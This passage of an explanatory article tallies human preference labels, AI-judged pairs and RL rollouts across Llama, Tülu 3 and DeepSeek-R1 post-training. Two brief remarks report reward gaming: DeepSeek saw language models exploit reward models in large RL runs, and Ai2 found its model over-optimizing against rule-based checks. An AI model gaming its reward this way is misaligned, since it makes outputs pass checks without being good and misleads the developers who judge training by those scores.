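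The Llama 2 paper also gives a smaller figure. For an experiment on safety data, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and up to 0.1 million safety samples. Meta had only 27,540 human demonstrations, so most of these samples probably came from rejection sampling too. A total of one million is hard to reconcile with "millions", though the experiment may have used an earlier or smaller dataset. Even the lower figure is enough to reverse the ratio, because if Meta selected each sample from just two responses, it scored 2 million responses, more than the 1.4 million human comparisons.

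The next table shows how much depends on the missing numbers. The rejection-sampling rows are hypothetical. The largest value of K comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which says Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt for its next generation of models.

| Responses counted | Arithmetic | Scored responses | Per human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shortest run (derived) | 200 × 512 | 102,400 | 0.07 |
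| PPO, longest run (derived) | 400 × 512 | 204,800 | 0.14 |
| Rejection sampling, K = 2 (hypothetical) | 1 million × 2 | 2 million | 1.4 |
| Rejection sampling, K = 10 (hypothetical) | 1 million × 10 | 10 million | 7.1 |
| Rejection sampling, K = 3 (hypothetical) | 2 million × 3 | 6 million | 4.2 |
| Rejection sampling, K = 30 (hypothetical) | 2 million × 30 | 60 million | 42 |

At 10 samples per prompt (K = 10), Meta would have needed only about 142,000 prompts to produce as many rejection samples as it had human comparisons. Its annotators wrote prompts throughout the 14 weeks, and Meta reused at least the adversarial ones for sampling. Meta therefore very likely scored more responses by machine than by hand, even though the only machine count derivable from its paper is lower than the human count.

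## 2024: Llama 3, human comparisons without a published total

For Llama 3, Meta did not publish the number of human comparisons, although it had for Llama 2. It did publish the typical number of responses sampled per prompt, 10 to 30, which it had not done for Llama 2. It did not give the number of prompts, so the total number of sampled responses is also undisclosed.

Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. In July it released updated versions under the name Llama 3.1, along with a model of 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta trained the July models. Meta trained the April models slightly differently and described them in an announcement and a model card (a short document published with a model).

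### Six rounds of training

Meta trained the July models in six rounds, each with five steps:

1. Annotators compared responses from the latest models.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far.
3. For each of the annotators' prompts, the best recent chat model produced several responses, typically 10 to 30, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta trained a model to imitate the picked responses, mixed with other data. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
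5. Meta trained the result with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Each round rebuilt the chat model, starting the fourth step from a model that had only learned to predict text. Earlier chat models contributed through the responses they had written.

DPO used fewer of the human comparisons than the reward model did. DPO generates no new responses during training, so Meta chose recent comparisons, whose responses were closest to what the current model would generate. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

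### How annotators graded and edited responses

For each prompt, an annotator read two responses from different models, picked one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The scale was almost the same as Llama 2's, but Meta dropped the margin from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the data grew. Meta also now trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better".

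The reward model's accuracy in Llama 2's safety tests implies that at least 56% of pairs had one of the two weaker grades. If the same share held for Llama 3 and those pairs were removed, Meta would have collected more than twice as many human preference labels as it trained on.

After choosing, annotators could also improve the chosen response. They either rewrote it themselves or told the model what to fix. An edited item therefore has three responses in a known order, edited over chosen over rejected, and the usual formula gives three comparisons (3 × 2 ÷ 2):

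- edited over chosen
- chosen over rejected
- edited over rejected

Only "chosen over rejected" records a choice between the two responses the annotator first read. "Edited over chosen" relies on the assumption that the edit improved the response, and "edited over rejected" follows from the other two. An edited item is best counted as one human preference label and three comparisons, plus some writing that neither number includes.

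If annotators added an edited third response to a fraction e of N items, the data contains N × (1 + 2e) comparisons. Meta says only that "a portion" of the data had three responses, so a million items could contain anywhere from one million to nearly three million comparisons.

When the model used tools such as a search engine, a single turn could include several messages (a search, reasoning about the results, an answer), and annotators judged each message separately. If both candidate messages had major problems, the annotator could edit one instead of stating a preference, so some of this human work may have produced no preference label.

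### Percentages without a total

Meta's statistics on the Llama 3 preference data look much like those it published for Llama 2, but with percentages instead of counts. All the figures here are Meta's.

| Measure | General English | Coding | Multilingual | Reasoning and tools | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons | 81.99% | 6.93% | 5.19% | 5.89% | 100% |
| Turns per dialogue | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
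| Tokens per example | 1,000.4 | 1,621.0 | 1,299.4 | 707.7 | 1,041.6 |
| Tokens per prompt | 36.4 | 113.8 | 77.1 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Tokens per response | 271.2 | 462.9 | 420.9 | 129.9 | 284.0 |

The table gives only shares and averages, which don't determine the size of the dataset. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons could match the shares exactly, with 8,199 in general English, 693 in coding, 519 multilingual and 589 in reasoning and tools, but so could one of 10 million. Readers could calculate the total from the token averages only if Meta had also published the number of tokens in the whole dataset.

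The table is at least internally consistent, since weighting each category by its share of comparisons reproduces the last column to within rounding. That wasn't true of Llama 2's table. Responses were slightly longer, averaging 284 tokens compared with 259 in the last Llama 2 batch.

Comparisons and examples are different units. Annotators compared responses at every turn of a conversation, and Meta split each conversation by turn. It defines an example as one response with its prompt, including any earlier conversation. A four-turn conversation with no edits would therefore give four comparisons and eight examples.

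### The claim of 10 million annotated examples

The April model card contains the only large count of human-annotated data that Meta published for Llama 3. In it, Meta says that the fine-tuning data includes public instruction datasets and "over 10M human-annotated examples". That is about seven times the 1,418,091 comparisons behind Llama 2, but Meta does not say how many of the examples are comparisons.

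Most of those 10 million examples may well have come from preference collection. Llama 2 had about 51 comparisons for every human demonstration, and Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space that he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences, according to Interconnects. But Meta did not report how many of the 10 million were comparisons, demonstrations, edits or other annotation.

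Meta didn't define "example" in the model card either. If it was using the word as it later did in the paper, each comparison counts as two examples, or three if it includes an edit. The 10 million examples would then come from at most 5 million human preference labels, or about 3.3 million if every comparison had an edit. Meta may have meant something else by the word, but the number of labels could be well below 10 million even if every example came from preference collection.

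The figure is also for the April models. The July model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), has a nearly identical sentence with "over 25M synthetically generated examples" in place of the human-annotated ones. Meta still collected human comparisons in every round, but it no longer gave a number for its human data. Meta said in its July announcement that it had used synthetic data generation for the "vast majority" of its SFT examples, which may explain the change.

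### Lambert's estimate of the cost

In the same Interconnects article, Lambert estimated that Meta had probably spent "$10-20 million plus" on preference data for the final model alone, and noted that the figure might leave out extensive experimentation and evaluation. He based the estimate on "the Llama 2 numbers and other rumors". He did not give a price per comparison or cite a contract, so this is an outsider's inference.

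The number of comparisons can't be worked out from the spending because the price per comparison is just as uncertain. Ten to twenty million dollars would be $7 to $14 per comparison if Meta had bought as many as for Llama 2, and $1 to $2 if it had bought 10 million. Lambert's estimate also rests partly on Llama 2's numbers, so using it to work out the Llama 3 count would be circular.

### How many responses Meta sampled

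Meta used DPO for the July models, so their training had no reinforcement-learning rollouts in the strict sense. The models did generate responses for rejection sampling, but the total can't be calculated without the number of prompts. At 10 to 30 responses per prompt, every 100,000 prompts would produce 1 to 3 million scored responses, or 6 to 18 million if Meta sampled again for the same prompts in all six rounds.

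A rough estimate of the ratio of rejection samples to human comparisons doesn't require the missing total. Meta says it sampled responses for each prompt collected during human annotation. If each comparison supplied one prompt and Meta used each prompt once, there were typically 10 to 30 rejection samples per comparison. The ratio would be higher if Meta sampled again for the same prompts in later rounds. If Meta sampled for only one prompt per conversation, the ratio would fall to roughly 3 to 8, because conversations averaged 3.8 turns. The estimate excludes tool use, where Meta skipped rejection sampling after seeing no gains.

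The SFT data also allows a rough estimate of the absolute scale. Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for SFT, and code made up 14.89% of the SFT data. If all of those examples were in the final mix, it held at least 18 million examples (2.7 million ÷ 0.1489). Multilingual data was 3.01% of the mix, and 18.8% of that came from rejection sampling, which would be about 103,000 examples. At 10 to 30 samples each, Meta would have scored 1 to 3 million responses for this category alone. The 18 million estimate is the weakest step, since Meta repeated some sources in the final mix and cut others down.

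Meta also used rule-based checks on some responses. It ran tests on generated code and had the model revise solutions that failed, which produced about a million coding dialogues. For mathematics, it sampled a varying number of solutions per problem and kept those that reached the correct answer, but it did not disclose how many it discarded. Verifiable rewards rely on the same kind of check, but here Meta used the results to select SFT data.

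Training for the April models did include rollouts, since Meta (2024) said in its announcement that it had combined SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Meta also said that training on preference rankings had greatly improved reasoning and coding. It did not disclose the number of rollouts, or the batch size and number of PPO steps needed to calculate it.

### Llama 4 and the Muse models

Meta made reinforcement learning a main stage again with Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta had found that too much SFT or DPO could restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning, so it used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its SFT data and removed more than half of it as too easy. For Behemoth, a model of nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, it removed 95%.

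Meta did not say how much data it started with, how many human preferences it collected or how many responses it sampled. It repeatedly filtered prompts by difficulty. For Behemoth, it did this partly by sampling several responses to a prompt and checking whether any succeeded, and a count of training rollouts alone could leave those samples out. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information with nearly the same title as Meta's *The Llama 4 Herd*, lists the same three stages.

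The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives Meta no credit for disclosing where Llama 4's new human-generated data came from, what instructions the workers had or how much they earned. It does give Meta credit for disclosing data size, but the figure is 22 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which doesn't indicate the number of preference labels.

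Meta replaced Llama with a new family, Muse, in April 2026. Graphs in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) show accuracy rising with the number of reinforcement-learning steps. The announcement does not give the number of prompts per step or responses per prompt, so the steps cannot be converted to rollouts. It reports how often at least one of 16 attempts at a training problem succeeded, but that is a measure of performance, and training may have used a different number of responses per prompt.

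The reward for Muse Spark combined correctness with a penalty for long reasoning, so at least some of its rollouts probably needed no human preference labels. Meta also worked with more than 1,000 physicians to curate health data, but did not say whether this included comparing responses or writing answers, or how many items they handled. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists Muse Spark's training data and methods as undisclosed.

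Meta later released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* describes its post-training as a mix of SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's assessment of responses it has sampled itself. Those responses would need to be counted separately from reinforcement-learning rollouts. The model card, reproduced in Interfaze's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, attributes the curation and enrichment of the training data to "external vendor networks and Meta personnel", but doesn't specify how much of that work, if any, consisted of comparing responses.

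## Late 2024: Tülu 3, preferences judged by a model and rewards checked by rules

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, trained its Tülu 3 models without asking people to compare any responses. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged the responses used for preference training, and short programs scored the responses during reinforcement learning. The number of reinforcement-learning samples per human preference label is therefore undefined for Tülu 3.

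Ai2's technical blog post *Tülu 3* (21 November 2024) accompanied the release of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). A 405B version followed at the end of January 2025 (AIwire, 2025). All three began as Llama 3.1 base models, which Meta had trained only to predict text, so their training did not include the human comparisons used for Meta's chat models. Ai2 fine-tuned them on about 939,000 examples, then trained them on preference pairs with DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning.

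Ai2 had far fewer people and less money for post-training than Meta. *Tülu 3*, a launch post in the newsletter Interconnects, puts Meta's post-training team at about 200 people. The post also criticizes open projects for relying mostly on one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which had only 60,000 samples. GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback's responses, so AI-judged preferences were already normal in open research. Tülu 3 used the same method with about six times as many pairs.

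### How Ai2 made a preference pair

For most of the data, Ai2 followed four steps:

1. Choose a prompt. Some prompts came from the fine-tuning data and some were new to the model. Ai2 also added constraints to existing prompts, such as a required word or a minimum length.
2. Sample four responses from a pool of open and proprietary models. For some prompts, Ai2 included a response from its own fine-tuned Tülu 3 model.
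3. Have GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. Average each response's four ratings. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and a random response with a lower average becomes the rejected one.

If the four averages are 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.5, the first response is the chosen one, and any of the other three may be the rejected one. Ai2 keeps a single pair from GPT-4o's 16 ratings.

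InstructGPT's reward model would have received six comparisons from a ranking of four responses, so Ai2's pair count is closer to a count of prompts than to InstructGPT's count of comparisons. If Ai2 had kept every comparison, its 334,302 pairs made this way could have become about 2 million (334,302 × 6) without any extra ratings. But in Ai2's experiments, performance improved as it added distinct prompts, while making more pairs from the same prompts brought no comparable gain.

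Ai2's preference data included responses from Tülu 3's own model, so the judgments covered the kind of text the model was currently writing, as Meta's weekly batches had for Llama 2. Ai2 found that DPO worked better with these responses than without them. Meta needed annotators for each new batch, whereas Ai2 could have GPT-4o judge new responses.

To make the other 19,890 pairs, Ai2 started with prompts containing several constraints and had a language model relax one constraint in each. A response to the relaxed prompt probably breaks the original prompt's constraints, so it became the rejected response. These pairs are synthetic, but they are not AI-judged preferences in the strict sense, because no person or model compared the two responses.

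### The 354,192 pairs

Ai2 counts 354,192 preference instances in total, but neither of the first two models used all of them. The first row and the column totals can be calculated by adding other counts, which are Ai2's.

| Source of prompts | Pairs | In the 8B mix | In the 70B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning prompts, reused | 116,355 | yes | yes |
| Existing prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | yes | yes |
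| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts reused from fine-tuning | 17,207 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts not used in fine-tuning | 82,783 | no | yes |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| Synthetic prompts with a relaxed constraint | 19,890 | yes | no |
| Total | 354,192 | 271,409 | 334,302 |

WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The 8B mix has 271,409 pairs, including the 19,890 synthetic pairs; the other 251,519 are AI-judged. The 70B mix excludes the synthetic pairs, so all 334,302 of its pairs are AI-judged. The mix that Ai2 released for the 405B model has about 361,000 pairs.

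The 8B and 70B mixes also differ in their responses, since each includes some generated by the model of that size. Many prompts appear in both mixes, so adding the two totals would count those prompts twice.

### Whether any human preference label entered the recipe

The DPO stage used no human preference labels. The original labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, came from GPT-4, and Ai2 put the dataset's prompts through the new pipeline.

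Ai2 trained a reward model on the same synthetic preference data, but in the final reinforcement-learning runs it used the model only to initialize PPO's value function, not to provide rewards.

Human judgments played a small part in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data includes 7,132 conversations from the Open Assistant project, in which volunteers wrote replies and ranked one another's. Ai2 used a subset containing the highest-rated replies, so the rankings helped decide which answers Tülu 3 imitated. These conversations were less than 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the rankings were not training targets.

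Human preferences had a larger indirect influence through GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on human feedback. Other developers did the same with several models in the response pool. When GPT-4o rates a clear answer above a confusing one, it may be applying something it learned from OpenAI's labelers. OpenAI has not published the number of those labels, so Ai2 can't count them. "No human preference labels" therefore describes what Ai2 collected and trained on, and doesn't mean that human preferences had no effect on the result.

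Ai2 also tested whether the choice of judge mattered by training DPO models on labels from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The results were similar, with GPT-4o mini and the 70B Llama slightly behind. The test shows that Ai2 could have swapped one strong AI judge for another, but it did not compare them with human labelers. The judges may also share biases, such as favoring long answers, that comparing them with each other would not reveal.

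### Rewards from answer keys and constraint checkers

Ai2 called its last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The 8B and 70B models trained on 29,946 prompts:

| Prompts | Number | How the program checks a response |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 7,473 | compares the final number with the reference answer |
| MATH, competition problems | 7,500 | extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference |
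| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | tests each constraint, such as a word limit |

A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned none. As in earlier RLHF, Ai2 subtracted a KL penalty:

objective = average of (verifiable reward − β × KL penalty)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The only relevant change from InstructGPT's objective is that the reward comes from a program instead of a reward model.

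Ai2 found that verifiable rewards worked better alone than with the reward model's scores added. The reward model was more useful as a starting point for the value function. Ai2 also found that the model being trained could over-optimize against rules. When Ai2 lowered β, the model moved further from its starting point and its average benchmark score fell. An answer key can't go out of date as a reward model can, but a response may still pass a narrow check and be poor in every other respect.

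The 405B model trained on the MATH problems alone, which Ai2 found worked better at that size than the full mixture.

### Counting the rollouts

Ai2's code documentation defines the episode number as the number of data points the model has trained on. With PPO and one response per prompt, an episode is one rollout. Ai2 also published nearly exact training commands in *Tulu3 Reproduction*, which is far more detail than Meta disclosed for Llama 3.

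Ai2 lists 100,000 total episodes for the original 8B model. That is 3.3 rollouts for each of the 29,946 prompts, or 0.37 per preference pair (100,000 ÷ 271,409). Counting only the AI-judged preferences raises the ratio to 0.40. The 70B model would have a ratio of 0.30 at the same number of episodes, and would have needed 334,302 to reach one rollout per preference pair.

The 100,000 is a training setting, however, and a developer may change the length of the run or choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from earlier in it. For Tülu 3.1 8B, an update from early 2025, Ai2 repeated the last stage of training from the same DPO model, with GRPO in place of PPO. Ai2's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B*, lists 10,000,000 total episodes but states that the actual checkpoint comes from episode 1,474,560.

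Each batch had 48 prompts with 16 responses each:

- 48 × 16 = 768 responses per batch
- 1,474,560 ÷ 768 = 1,920 batches
- 1,474,560 ÷ 271,409 = 5.4 rollouts per preference pair

In the calculation, each response is one data point, which fits Ai2's effective batch size of 768. If Ai2 counted prompts instead, there would be 16 times as many responses, about 23.6 million. Ai2 split each batch into two minibatches and trained on it once, so 1,920 batches of rollouts gave 3,840 parameter updates.

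| Model | Rollouts | Preference pairs | Rollouts per pair (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, PPO | 100,000 (stated setting) | 271,409 | 0.37 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, planned run | 10,000,000 (stated setting) | 271,409 | 36.8 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, released checkpoint | 1,474,560 (stated) | 271,409 | 5.4 |

Using the planned total for Tülu 3.1 would overstate its ratio of rollouts to preference pairs almost sevenfold. The two released models share all their preference data, and Ai2 raised the ratio from 0.37 to 5.4 by changing only the reinforcement-learning stage.

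The 405B model's planned total would also be misleading, because Ai2 stopped training earlier than it had intended. It ran into limits on its computing resources and released the last checkpoint it had saved. The run needed 256 GPUs at once. The answer keys could still have been used to check more rollouts, and Ai2 thought that further training might have raised scores on MATH, which had not leveled off.

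### Dividing by zero human labels

Tülu 3.1 used 1,474,560 rollouts and no human labels, so its ratio of rollouts to human labels is undefined.

For a model trained without human preference labels, it makes more sense to give the number of rollouts and state that the number of labels is zero than to call the ratio of rollouts to labels infinite. The ratio does grow as the number of labels shrinks, from about 1,475 with 1,000 labels to 1,474,560 with one. But writing "infinite" for runs with no labels would hide the difference between Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1, whose listed rollout counts differ by a factor of almost 15. It would also hide the much larger size of DeepSeek-R1's run if its developers had used no human labels.

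Ai2 used no human preference labels for Tülu 3, whereas Meta did use them for Llama 3 but has not published how many.

### How much reinforcement learning added

The table gives Ai2's benchmark scores before and after the last stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
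| 70B | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| 405B | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

At 8B, most of the improvement after fine-tuning came from DPO on AI-judged preferences, which used no rollouts. DPO raised the model's GSM8K score by 8.1 points, MATH by 10.5 and IFEval by 8.3, and RLVR then added 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3. Some of DPO's gains may have been easier to achieve because it came first.

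Ai2 (2025) reported that RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405B than at the two smaller sizes, and likened this to findings in DeepSeek's report on R1. The 405B model gained the most, 7.4 points, but I would not infer much of a trend from three models, and the 70B model gained less than the 8B one. RLVR for the 405B model also used only MATH problems, so that model differed from the smaller ones in training data as well as size. DPO had lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so nearly half of the RLVR gain made up for that loss.

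The IFEval gains have a different problem. Ai2 took the constraints in its training prompts from IFEval's list of instruction types, so the benchmark tests the model on kinds of constraint it has practiced. Models did much worse on a second test that Ai2 wrote with new constraints.

### The human work that remained

Ai2's model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B* describes the training data as a mix of public, synthetic and human-created datasets. People mostly contributed writing, much of which predates Tülu 3.

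Users typed the WildChat prompts while asking ChatGPT for help. Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant conversations, and paid annotators wrote the 9,500 instructions and answers in No Robots, another dataset in the fine-tuning mix. OpenAI's contractors wrote the GSM8K problems and solutions. The MATH problems come from mathematics competitions, so people wrote those and worked out the answers too. Google researchers devised the IFEval instruction types and the programs that check them. Ai2 staff chose the datasets, wrote the instructions for GPT-4o, and decided which four qualities it should rate.

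Unlike a preference label, a reference answer can be used to score every new response to its problem without a reward model. Tülu 3.1's training used 1,474,560 rollouts, about 49 for each of its 29,946 prompts, and none required extra work from the people who wrote the 14,973 mathematics problems and answers. Ai2 kept using verifiable rewards in its later Olmo 3 models.

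## 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and millions of samples scored without human raters

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, trained its R1-Zero model with about 5.3 million rollouts and no human preference labels. Programs scored every response, as in the last stage of Tülu 3's training. R1-Zero was an experiment in teaching a model to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 together with DeepSeek-R1, a more polished model. R1's training also included a short period of reinforcement learning on preferences, in which another language model judged helpfulness.

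DeepSeek describes R1-Zero and R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that it later revised. The revised version gives the three numbers needed to calculate R1-Zero's total rollouts. It gives less information about R1, so that model's total remains unknown.

### How DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's responses

Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations for R1-Zero because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It gave the base model a question and an instruction to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO.

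Each response's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a verifiably correct answer or working code and one for keeping the reasoning between the required markers.

DeepSeek chose not to use a reward model for reasoning questions because it had seen language models exploit reward models during large reinforcement-learning runs. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Answer keys don't need retraining, but they limit which questions a developer can use. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for example, because they are hard to check.

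R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### 5,324,800 rollouts

DeepSeek states that it trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. The total is derived:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 rollouts

That is 3.6 times the count for Tülu 3.1 and 20.8 times the count for one InstructGPT run. The responses were also much longer. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, while InstructGPT's limit was 1,000.

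The calculation depends on what DeepSeek means by a step. A caption in the preprint defines it as a single update of the model. The model didn't generate new responses before every update, though. It generated 8,192 at a time, and DeepSeek split them at random into 16 minibatches of 512 and used each minibatch for one update. The 10,400 steps therefore came from 650 rounds of generation (10,400 ÷ 16), which gives the same total:

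650 × 8,192 = 5,324,800

DeepSeek calls a whole round of 8,192 responses one "rollout", and R1-Zero had 650 of these over 10,400 training steps. This terminology makes it easy to mistake each step for a full round and multiply 10,400 by 8,192, which gives about 85 million responses, 16 times too many.

The training time also fits the smaller total better. DeepSeek used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which allows 18 minutes for each of 650 rounds. With 10,400 rounds, each would have lasted about 69 seconds, including the update. A response at the 32,768-token limit would then have to be generated at 480 tokens per second or faster, compared with at least 30 in an 18-minute round.

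DeepSeek estimates that the R1-Zero run cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This is just under 4 cents per rollout, including the updates. Lambert's estimate for Llama 3 implied $1 to $14 per human comparison, or the cost of roughly 26 to 370 R1-Zero rollouts. Even at $1 per comparison, the difference helps explain why a developer would prefer answer keys where they exist.

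### A mismatch in the number of questions

DeepSeek says that 10,400 steps corresponded to 1.6 epochs, or passes through the training questions. This doesn't agree with its own description of the data. At 32 questions per step, the run drew 332,800 questions, counting repeats. If that was 1.6 passes, the training set held 208,000 questions:

332,800 ÷ 1.6 = 208,000

The preprint's data table lists only 80,000 reasoning prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which the table seems to omit, so the total may be 88,000. The table also lists 66,000 general prompts about helpfulness, and the text adds 12,000 about harmlessness. R1-Zero's rules couldn't score either group, and including both still doesn't close the gap.

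| Prompts counted | Number | Passes in 10,400 steps (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts in the table | 80,000 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning prompts plus bug-fixing problems | 88,000 | 3.8 |
| All prompts in the table | 146,000 | 2.3 |
| All prompts in the table and text | 166,000 | 2.0 |
| Number implied by 1.6 epochs | 208,000 | 1.6 |

Rounding isn't the cause either, because anything from 1.55 to 1.65 epochs would imply a training set of about 202,000 to 215,000 questions.

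DeepSeek may have trained R1-Zero on more questions than the table lists. It later fine-tuned R1 on 395,285 mathematics examples, about 15 for every mathematics prompt in the table, so it may well have had more questions available. But it could also have kept many correct answers to the same question. The epoch figure may instead be a mistake, or left over from a different version of the run. DeepSeek doesn't explain the mismatch where it describes the settings or the data.

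The rollout count would be wrong only if the number of steps or the batch size were wrong. At 32 questions per step, 1.6 epochs over 80,000 to 88,000 questions would take 4,000 to 4,400 steps and produce 2.0 to 2.3 million rollouts. Such a short run seems unlikely, because DeepSeek describes a surge in the model's use of the word "wait" after step 8,000 and a longer response limit from step 8,200. The total of 5.3 million rollouts is therefore more reliable than the number of questions. Each question had about 61 to 67 rollouts if the data table is right, or about 26 if the epoch figure is right.

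### How many rollouts went into R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 to fix this, and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of "cold-start" examples, made largely by cleaning up R1-Zero's reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on questions that rules could score, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
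3. It sampled responses from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and used them with other data to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base again.
4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, which produced the released model.

The third stage started again from the base model, much as Meta had rebuilt Llama 3 in every round. Reinforcement learning in the second stage therefore affected the released model only through the responses it helped produce. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts affected it even less directly, because they trained a separate model that supplied material for the cold start. The 5.3 million figure is therefore not the number of rollouts for R1.

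| Run | Steps | Rollouts (derived) | Source of the main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 (stated) | 5,324,800 | Rules |
| R1, first reinforcement-learning stage | undisclosed | undisclosed | Rules |
| R1, second stage, before preference rewards | 1,300 (derived) | 665,600 | Rules |
| R1, second stage, with preference rewards | 400 (stated) | 204,800 | Rules and reward models |

DeepSeek states that the second stage had 1,700 steps. If the batch size stayed at 512, that makes 870,400 rollouts (1,700 × 512). DeepSeek says only that it kept most of the first stage's settings and that the main change was a lower sampling temperature.

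DeepSeek gives the batch size for the first stage but not the number of steps. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), gives the same settings for both stages and again states the number of steps only for the second.

DeepSeek reports 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 and 101,000 for R1-Zero, which allows a rough guess at the length of the first stage. If R1's steps took as long on average as R1-Zero's, there was time for about 4,200 steps. About 2,500 of them would belong to the first stage, which would make about 1.3 million rollouts. The true number could be lower, because some of the 41,000 hours may have gone to fine-tuning and because R1 began reinforcement learning with long responses, whereas R1-Zero's started short and grew. It could also be higher, because R1-Zero had the higher length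 limit at the end.

The table excludes the responses sampled between the two reinforcement-learning stages. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 reasoning examples from this rejection sampling. It says it generated several responses per prompt, but not how many. If half the responses were correct and readable enough to keep, it sampled about 1.2 million. Rules couldn't score all of them, so for some questions DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, compared the response with a reference answer, which isn't an AI-judged preference.

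DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, from Alibaba, with the same batch settings as R1-Zero. Its rollouts aren't part of these totals.

### Preferences judged by DeepSeek-V3

Poems and advice have no answer key, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for general prompts, one to score helpfulness and one to score safety.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order to reduce bias toward the first or second position. Following the judging prompt, it wrote its own answer first, then compared the two responses and chose one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one response through a tie to "significantly better" for the other. DeepSeek averaged the four scores and kept a pair only if the difference exceeded 1. It also kept the overall lengths of chosen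 and rejected responses similar so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long answers.

DeepSeek doesn't say how many points it gave each verdict. If "slightly better" counted as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, four verdicts of "slightly better" would average exactly 1, and DeepSeek would have discarded the pair. Meta had likewise dropped the weaker grades of human preference from Llama 3's training data. DeepSeek-V3 made 264,000 judgments on the 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek kept, plus an undisclosed number on the pairs it discarded. Since the four judgments on each pair concern the same two responses, 66,000 is the better figure to compare with other preference datasets.

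None of these pairs is a human preference label. DeepSeek-V3 had itself been trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so human judgments may have indirectly influenced its labels, as they probably did GPT-4o's in Tülu 3.

To train its safety reward model, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines. The main text doesn't state whether people or a language model marked the responses. The preprint's author notes list Zhuoshu Li and Yu Wu as leaders of data labeling for the whole project, but don't specify what the labelers worked on. Even if people marked every response, these would be ratings of single responses, not human preference labels. DeepSeek's supplementary text casts some doubt on this because it describes both the safety and helpfulness reward models as trained on "ranked responses". The main text is more specific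 and contrasts the single responses used for safety with the pairs used for helpfulness.

The number of helpfulness pairs matches the 66,000 general prompts in the table of reinforcement-learning data, where the output type is also "ranked responses". DeepSeek may have used the same prompts to train the reward model and then R1, or the table may list the reward model's data. The safety figures differ, with 106,000 prompts for the reward model and 12,000 for reinforcement learning.

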